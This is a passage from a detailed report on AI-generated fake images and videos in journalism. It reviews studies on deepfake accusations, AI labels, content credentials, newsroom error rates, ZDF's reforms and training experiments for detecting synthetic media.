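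The video results date from before convincing video generators were widely available, and a newer experiment did find a dividend. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine video of an American state politician with slurred speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. The false claim raised ratings of the politician's leadership by 1.22 points on a seven-point scale.

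That figure probably overstates the liar's dividend, because the comparison was with a politician who had admitted fault. The researchers estimated that only 0.20 of the 1.22 points came from participants being more inclined to think the video was fake.

False accusations can also come from someone other than the person in the video. Hameleers and Marquart (2023), in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, showed 788 Dutch adults a genuine video of the politician Frans Timmermans talking about EU climate policy. Some also saw a fabricated fact-check that called it either inaccurate or a deepfake. Both accusations made the video seem less credible, and the effect persisted three days later, but neither changed support for the policy. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the accusation of inaccuracy, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. In a pretest with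 108 people, the video's average credibility rating was 4.37 out of 7 without a fact-check and 3.78 after the deepfake accusation.

A politician's attempt to dismiss genuine material as fake can fail because of their reputation. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, said that an authentic leaked recording of him was AI-generated. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) analysed 105 of the most-liked replies and found that 91.4% expressed distrust of his statement and 1.9% accepted it. Many people argued that AI could not have produced the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices. Popular replies are a poor sample of public opinion, and the argument about overlapping voices is weaker now that AI audio software has improved.

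### What an AI label does to readers

Newsrooms might try to settle such disputes by labelling every picture that involves AI. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a study for the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, tested this approach with 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Each participant judged the claims in 24 social media posts, which paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI images, and a third saw labels that were wrong a third of the time.

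Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims illustrated by AI images when the images were labelled, and 82.1% when they weren't. But people who saw labels were less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They seem to have treated "AI-generated" as a sign of falsehood and trusted unlabelled pictures too much. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

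Readers may also doubt labels that are correct. In the group whose labels were all accurate, 48.9% thought some human-made images had been labelled by mistake, though the survey question may have suggested this.

A warning can also have too little effect. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) describes experiments in which people watched a deepfake video and then answered questions about a person's guilt. Most relied on the video even after an explicit warning that it was fake, though the framing of the task may partly explain this.

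A more specific label, such as "The family used AI to blur pictures on the wall" instead of "AI-generated", might avoid some of the confusion, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested only the shorter kind.

### Who loses under a strict rule

A newsroom could avoid many of these arguments by accepting only signed pictures, or only work from people it already knows. But requiring signatures would exclude most witnesses, because few phones can sign a picture.

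It would also exclude people who can't safely identify themselves. During Iran's crackdown on protesters in January 2026, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained anyone with protest footage. Alimardani and Rigot describe photographs of blood on a pavement in Shiraz that showed only the ground, because the photographer would have risked being seen by raising the phone higher. Such pictures are harder to verify because they have no skyline to match with a map.

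Apps such as ProofMode and Tella let witnesses control what identifying information they attach to their evidence. Adam Rose of the Starling Lab, a data-integrity research programme, warns in an article for Poynter (2026) that a phone's serial number alone could endanger a whistleblower.

Rejecting every file without content credentials would rule out nearly everything in archives, because consumer cameras have been able to add the credentials only since late 2023. Archivists can still publish a hash of each file to expose later changes. People have published hashes in The New York Times' classified advertisements since at least 1995, according to Rose. But a hash can't show what happened to a picture before the hash was calculated.

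A rule that favours known contributors would keep out honest new freelancers and still admit fakes from familiar suppliers such as SalamPix and PeaceVoice. A writer with no bylines can still join a video call and give an editor phone numbers for the people they interviewed.

Supporters of content credentials can reply that a missing record should lead to more checks, not automatic rejection. Rose, like IPTC, expects a missing record to become a warning sign once signed pictures become the norm. How strong that warning should be depends on how many genuine pictures have a record.

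Suppose that 50 of 1,000 pictures are fake and that none of the fakes has a valid camera record. If only 0.5% of the genuine pictures have one, an editor learns almost nothing from a missing record, because it raises the chance that a picture is fake from 5% to just over 5%. If 90% of the genuine pictures have one, 145 pictures lack a record and about a third of those are fake. That would justify a phone call and a request for the original file. But an editor who rejected every picture without a record would still lose 95 genuine pictures while stopping 50 fakes.

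On a busy day, though, the desk may not have time for the phone call, and the picture goes unused. The desk can at least record it as "unconfirmed" instead of "fake" and keep the sender's details, so someone can check it again if a second clip or a satellite image turns up.

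## Which measures have been shown to reduce errors

To calculate its error rate, a picture desk needs a log of every item it used, rejected or left unconfirmed, and a reliable count of its mistakes. No newsroom seems to have published both, so claims about which measures reduce errors rest mostly on individual cases, surveys, and experiments with people who don't work in news.

### What proof would need

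Showing that a measure reduces errors requires comparing error rates with and without it. Tobitt's running list of AI mistakes in journalism helps editors see how fakes get in, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate because it doesn't count the articles that newsrooms checked and published without trouble.

Newsrooms can count only the errors that somebody has found, and those that look harder find more. DW found the Mahabad fake only when it rechecked old pictures in 2026. A chart of fakes by year of discovery would make 2026 look unusually bad for agency pictures, partly because people had started looking. A newsroom could avoid this problem by rechecking a random sample of its published pictures in the same way before and after it introduces a new measure.

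The number of items published matters because two fakes among 500 pictures is a far worse record than two among 500,000. If a publisher ran half as many stories and made half as many mistakes, its checking would be no better than before.

Comparing a newsroom's errors from one year to the next can mislead because the fakes also change. A newsroom that trained its staff in 2025 might publish more fakes in 2026 because it received more and they were better made, even if the training helped. A better test would be to train staff on randomly chosen desks or shifts and compare them with the rest over the same months. The newsroom would also have to count the genuine items that staff rejected, since they could publish fewer fakes just by rejecting more of everything.

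Fakes are also rare, which makes improvements hard to detect. Suppose that one published picture in 1,000 is fake and that a new check halves that rate. Researchers would need about 47,000 pictures with the check and 47,000 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. A newsroom that published 500 pictures a day would take about six months to publish that many, and somebody would then have to examine all 94,000 for fakes.

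### Ten fakes and five measures

Without such a trial, the known cases offer a rough guide. The table below judges whether five measures would have stopped ten of the fakes described earlier:

- **Looking** means enlarging a picture, watching a clip closely or reading an article carefully.
- **Tracing** means searching for earlier copies, the original file, or evidence that the people and things in an article exist.
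- **Detector** includes software that reads watermarks.
- **Camera record** means refusing any picture or video without a valid content credential from a camera.
- **Calling** means speaking to the photographer, the uploader, the supplier or the writer.

The judgements are inferences made with hindsight from published accounts. Only the three marked "tested" are based on running software on the item itself.

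| Item | Looking | Tracing | Detector | Camera record | Calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZDF's clip of a mother and children | Yes | Probably | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| SalamPix's Tehran street scene | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes | Perhaps |
| Polaris's picture of Maduro | Yes | Probably | Yes (tested) | Yes | Probably |
| The flotilla picture in Slovenia | Probably | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
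| The Afghan earthquake pictures | No | Probably | Yes (tested) | Yes | Perhaps |
| Fox's food-stamp videos | Perhaps | Probably | Perhaps | Yes | Probably |
| The portrait of Alex Pretti | No | Probably | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps |
| Margaux Blanchard's Wired feature | No | Probably | No (tested) | Doesn't apply | Perhaps |
| The Sun-Times reading list | No | Yes | Perhaps | Doesn't apply | Perhaps |
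| The Hoskins column | No | Perhaps | Perhaps | Doesn't apply | Perhaps |

Tracing is rated "yes" or "probably" in nine of the ten cases, compared with four for looking. Part of that gap exists because fact-checkers often expose fakes by tracing them, so fakes that can't be traced are less likely to appear on lists of known fakes. Calling is mostly rated "perhaps" because a hoaxer can answer the phone and, in the reading list case, the writer was a real person.

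Requiring a camera record would have stopped all seven visual fakes, assuming none of them had one. But it would also have excluded most genuine eyewitness footage, and requiring newsrooms to speak to whoever filmed an event would have excluded Mehr's missile video from Minab. A full comparison would need a second table listing the genuine items each measure would have excluded.

The table also assumes that staff carry out each check, which Wired's staff did not do for the Blanchard feature. A check that stops 90% of fakes stops only 45% if staff skip it half the time.

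### Guidelines and accidents in the Hannover survey

The best repeated count of accidentally published AI-generated images and video comes from Hochschule Hannover's survey of the German picture market. In January and February 2026, Bauernschmitt asked picture buyers whether they or their publication had ever unintentionally published such material, as he had a year earlier. Some of the answers seem discouraging for those who hope written rules will help.

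| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Had ever published AI material by accident | 18.6% of 226 | 23.6% of 225 |
| Had guidelines on AI tools | 38.6% of 223 | 55.7% of 228 |
| Published some AI-generated images in the previous year | 44.1% | 66.8% |
| AI-generated share of all images published in the previous year | 1.1% | 1.7% |

Guidelines and accidents both became much more common, but this doesn't show that guidelines fail, because the question about accidents covers a respondent's whole past. Even if every outlet had adopted perfect rules in March 2025 and made no mistakes since, those that had made one earlier would still have to answer yes. The figure could fall only if different people took part in the survey.

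The rise in accidents is also small enough to be chance. The percentages correspond to 42 people in the first survey and 53 in the second. The difference is about 1.3 times its standard error, while statisticians usually look for about two. If nothing had changed, random samples of this size would still differ by at least this much about one time in five. The increase in guidelines is about 3.6 times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation for it. (Both calculations treat the respondents as a random sample, but professional associations recruited them, and they could skip questions.)

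Only 50.9% of the picture buyers worked for journalistic media. Another 28.7% worked in advertising or public relations, and the rest for other kinds of media. Kaptur's description of the 23.6% as "media outlets" therefore overstates what the survey shows about newsrooms. An advertising designer who unknowingly bought an AI-generated picture of a sunset could have answered yes. That would be an easy mistake, since about 432 million of the 894 million images on Adobe's stock site were AI-generated, according to Bauernschmitt. The survey's question about guidelines was also broad. It asked about the use of AI tools, and rules on making illustrations with AI may not cover checking a picture from an agency.

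The published results don't compare accidents at outlets with and without guidelines. Such a comparison would be hard to interpret, because an accident may prompt an outlet to write guidelines. Bauernschmitt suggests that the accidents may have made people more careful about AI images.

The survey would have been more useful if it had asked how many accidents each outlet had in the past year. The outlets it covered published about 2.26 million images in 2025. If each of the 53 people who answered yes had one accident that year, the rate would be roughly one in 43,000 images. If each had a hundred, it would be about one in 430. The survey results are consistent with either rate, and they would not include mistakes that nobody noticed.

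### New rules after a scandal

Within days of the broadcast with the Sora clip, ZDF announced that it would retrain employees on AI material and review its internal processes, heise online reported. In March 2026 its leadership took a five-point plan to the television council, which supervises the broadcaster. According to Particle.news' *ZDF Unveils Five-Point Plan After AI Imagery Failures in ‘heute journal’*, a digest of other outlets' reports, the plan covered knowledge of AI, stricter checks on sources, new editorial workflows and a stronger internal warning system. Editors also promised to rely more on ZDF's own footage. Particle.news' *ZDF Re-Elects Norbert Himmler as Intendant With Strong Council Vote* adds that staff must document where every piece of video came from and will have to take training in spotting synthetic media.

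The documentation rule looks the most promising for a case like this one, because anyone who had to record the clip's source would have had to look for it and might have noticed the name of an AI video generator on the screen. The value of the training is harder to judge. ZDF's editor-in-chief, Bettina Schausten, told the council that the mistake "could have been easily avoided", according to osna.fm's *Himmler Re‑elected as ZDF Director Amid AI‑Video Scandal, Vows Comprehensive Verification Overhaul*. She was probably right, but if so, the clip took little expertise to recognise as AI-generated.

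ZDF already had internal rules on AI material before the scandal, and it said that using the clip without a journalistic reason and an explanation had broken them. Its *Guiding principles for the use of Generative AI*, an undated public statement, also requires two sources, neither of which can be generative AI. More rules will help only if staff follow them more reliably than they followed the old ones.

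At the council session, Nathanael Liminski, the media minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, went further and said the news should not show images for which ZDF has no authentic original. Taken literally, that would exclude much witness footage, since many clips reach a newsroom only after several people have copied them.

ZDF doesn't seem to have published any figures on whether the measures work, and counting fakes would take a long time to show whether they do. It had two known fakes in early 2026. If its usual rate was two a year and the measures changed nothing, it would still have a 14% chance of having no fakes in the next year. It would need about 18 months without a fake before the probability of such a run by luck fell to 5%. Even then, nobody could tell which of the five points had helped, because ZDF introduced them together.

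ZDF could measure compliance much sooner. It could check how many of 200 clips from last month's programmes have a record of their source, and how many of those records are accurate. A low score would show within weeks that the rule wasn't working, though the check wouldn't prove that fewer fakes were getting through.

An older reform shows why a comparison is needed. Reuters tightened its photo editing after the Beirut scandal of 2006 but still distributed the altered photograph of the Princess of Wales in 2024. Its rivals also distributed the photograph, so the error is weak evidence about Reuters' own rules. A long period without a scandal does not show that the rules worked either, unless rivals had more scandals over the same years.

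### Experiments with journalists

Researchers have run very few controlled tests of ways to help journalists avoid publishing false material. *Interventions to Counter Misinformation* (Blair, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 155 randomised studies for the US government's aid agency. Fifty-six of them tested corrections of false claims, and only three dealt with journalism. Two of those three tested how readers reacted to different kinds of article, and the other tested an intervention on journalists themselves.

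The researchers also asked 138 experts how to divide a budget for fighting misinformation in developing countries. Training for journalists was among the three most popular choices, but it was also among the least studied, so the experts had almost no trials to base their opinion on. The review came out in July 2023, before most of the fakes in the table appeared.

The one study that intervened on journalists was a field experiment by Graves, Nyhan and Reifler, published in 2016. Some reporters at 82 American newspapers received a letter about the professional prestige of fact-checking, and others received one about readers' demand for it. Newspapers whose reporters received the first letter ran more fact-checking coverage, while the second letter had no significant effect. The researchers counted how often newspapers covered fact-checking, so the study can't show whether they made fewer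 mistakes. It does show that researchers can run a randomised trial across dozens of working newsrooms and measure the results in print. It also gives managers a reason to present verification as part of being a good journalist rather than a way to please readers.

The most encouraging result comes from science reporting. Berger, Kerkhof and Noske (2026), in *Improving science literacy in the newsroom*, randomly assigned 260 German journalists to watch or not watch a video of about seven minutes on how to report research (PNAS Nexus press release, *Improving scientific accuracy in journalism*). The video taught them to check who funded a study, who took part, what the statistics meant, whether the study established a cause, and whether the graphics were fair. Both groups then wrote headlines for stories about studies that people often misinterpret. Those who had seen the video got 64% of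 the headlines right, compared with 36% in the other group.

That is a large effect for seven minutes, although the journalists probably still had the lesson fresh in their minds. Berger and colleagues also examined 268 published articles, and the results suggest that journalists who had seen the video made fewer factual mistakes. They call this part of the study exploratory, so it needs to be replicated. But it compared errors in real articles between two randomly chosen groups, which is close to the standard of proof needed for claims about verification.

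A similar video on verification might help less, because the evidence can be harder to get. A reporter can often find a study's sample size in the study itself, but a picture editor who wants the original file has to find the photographer, who may be in a war zone or may not exist. The trained journalists also flagged more possible mistakes in existing articles. This is useful if the mistakes were real, but some of the flags may have come from general suspicion, which would make a picture desk reject more genuine material.

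*Can journalists be empowered through training and resources to counter misinformation?* (Bandiera and colleagues, 2022) describes a much more relevant trial, of a programme that the media support organisation Internews ran for journalists in Bolivia. Of 145 eligible journalists, the researchers randomly chose 73 to invite and left the other 72 as a comparison group. Those invited could attend three two-hour workshops, led with the Spanish fact-checkers Maldita.es, on reverse image search, photo forensics, metadata and geolocation. They also received regular reports on viral stories and could apply for about $200 to produce an article.

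Sixty-three of the 73 came to at least one workshop, and 53 completed all the assignments. About a year later, the researchers surveyed both groups and collected what the journalists had published and shared online. Comparing the groups could have shown whether lessons in verification lead journalists to produce less material resembling misinformation.

The trial's fieldwork ended in April 2021, but its registry entry lists no results or paper. Researchers sometimes leave a study unpublished because it found no effect, and sometimes because they run out of time or money, so the missing results don't show whether the intervention worked. Any results would also have limits, because the journalists got training, money and tips together, which makes it hard to tell which of them mattered, and because the workshops took place before convincing image generators were available.

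Organisations often evaluate training through interviews, as with another programme that Internews ran in Bolivia in 2021 and 2022. INSPIRES (2023) interviewed people from Internews and its local partners, who said that participants had gained skills and motivation. Participants also found digital tools for detecting fake images easy to use. Such interviews can help improve a course, but they don't show whether the journalists later published fewer fakes, and people who ran or enjoyed a programme tend to speak well of it.

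Studies of students give reasons to be cautious about training. Blair and colleagues describe an experiment in Tanzania in which several months of extra training in reporting and production did not detectably improve media students' knowledge of journalism. Sencan and Soydal (2025) found that two groups of university students became more aware of verification tools after taking a fact-checking module, but many did not perform well when they had to check something themselves.

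Many journalists have had no training for researchers to evaluate. Sarrionandia, Peña-Fernández and colleagues surveyed 504 media professionals in Spain's Basque Country in the spring of 2024 (*Artificial Intelligence Training in Media*, 2025). Only 14.1% had received any training in AI, and 8.5% had received it from their employer. The figure was 5.8% in television and 6.3% among presenters. The survey covered AI training in general, so even fewer may have learned to check synthetic media. More employers have probably offered courses since then.

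No published trial has compared how many fakes were published by newsrooms that used detectors, content credentials or a fixed order of checks and by newsrooms that did not. The role-playing study of the DeFake detector examined how journalists used the tool, but did not measure how much it would reduce their errors at work.

### Searching for the source

Tracing did well in the table, and there is some experimental evidence on it from the general public. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* tested two methods on 2,666 adults in Germany. One group learned lateral reading, which means leaving a website to find out what others say about it. Another learned to search for evidence about a particular claim. Both methods made people slightly better at telling good information from bad, but some effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

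Looking up a false story online can make people more likely to believe it, according to research cited in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026). Editors face the same risk when a search turns up a hoaxer's earlier bylines, as happened with Victoria Goldiee.

These results probably understate what a professional can achieve, because an editor can also contact the people quoted in an article, as Nicholas Hune-Brown did, whereas participants in an online experiment usually work only online. But no study seems to have tested that kind of checking with journalists, so the measure that looks best in the table has very little experimental support.

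### Teaching people to recognise AI pictures

The evidence on training people to judge pictures by eye is better. Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson using 50 AI-generated pictures and seven real ones. The lesson covered malformed bodies, waxy skin, objects that couldn't work, impossible shadows and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. The instructor also warned them not to rely on any single clue. The analysts judged about 40 pictures before the lesson and 40 afterwards, roughly half of them AI-generated, and could take as long as they wanted.

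One group of analysts saw picture set A before the lesson and set B afterwards, while the other group saw set B first. The paper reports that training raised accuracy from 72% to 81%, mostly because analysts accepted more of the real photographs as genuine.

The 9-point figure overstates the gain. It comes from subtracting one group's change in accuracy from the other's. Both groups had the lesson, so its average effect cancels out, and the remainder mainly reflects one set of pictures being easier than the other. Estimating the lesson's effect requires comparing accuracy on the same set of pictures before and after the lesson, which the paper's published coefficients make possible.

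| Correct answers | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures in set A | 72% | 78% |
| All pictures in set B | 68% | 73% |
| AI-generated pictures, both sets | about 78% | about 86% |
| Real photographs, both sets | about 64% | about 67% |

On these figures, accuracy rose by 5 or 6 points, mostly because analysts recognised more fakes. Other results in the paper are consistent with this. Analysts with no forensic experience improved by 9.2 points, those with less than a year by 5.4, and those with more than a year by 2.0, an average of about 5.5. A separate measure of the analysts' ability to tell real pictures from fakes also showed a statistically significant improvement.

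The lesson therefore probably helped, and beginners may have gained most, though each of those groups had only about ten people. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because no group judged both sets without a lesson. The researchers also tested the analysts immediately after the lesson, using still pictures from generators that were current at least two years ago.

Half the pictures in the test were fake, but nearly all the pictures a picture desk receives are genuine. Suppose a desk receives 1,000 pictures, 50 of them fake, and its editors perform as the analysts did. The lesson would raise the number of fakes they catch from about 39 to 43. It would also reduce the number of genuine pictures they wrongly call fake, but only from about 340 to 310. No desk could reject that many genuine pictures, so even trained editors would have to check suspicious pictures further instead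 of rejecting them on appearance alone.

Earlier training studies found a less favourable trade-off. In one that Kamali and colleagues cite, training made people almost 20 points better at recognising AI-generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. On the same 1,000 pictures, that would mean catching 10 more fakes and rejecting about 48 more genuine pictures. Such training would increase correct judgements overall only if more than a fifth of the pictures were fake.

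The teaching method also matters. In another study, people who got a written checklist of visual clues, without example pictures or feedback, did not improve significantly. Emailing newsroom staff a list of things to look for may therefore do very little to reduce errors.

### Trials that newsrooms could run

Because fakes are rare, a newsroom could test a new procedure by having someone outside the picture desk make new fakes and slip them into the incoming feed. A block in the publishing system would keep them from reaching readers. Shifts chosen at random would use the new procedure, such as searching for earlier copies of every war picture, while the others would work as usual.

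A trial using planted fakes would need far fewer items than one counting natural errors. If 30% of the planted fakes got past editors working as usual and 15% got past those using the new procedure, about 120 fakes in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. At two fakes a day, the trial would take four months. Editors who knew about the trial would be more alert than normal, but this would affect both groups. The planted fakes might still be easier or harder to spot than those hoaxers send.

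Agencies could test measures on their suppliers. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) experimented with 312 health-related press releases from nine press offices. They reworded some so that the claims matched the evidence, and added warnings about cause and effect to others. They aimed to improve the news by changing the material reporters receive, without retraining anyone.

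A picture agency such as ANP could do something similar by asking a random half of its partner agencies to send the original camera file with every war picture. The same forensic team could examine a sample from both halves without knowing which was which. ANP would also have to count the genuine pictures it lost because a photographer couldn't safely provide the file, or had only a phone and a bad connection.
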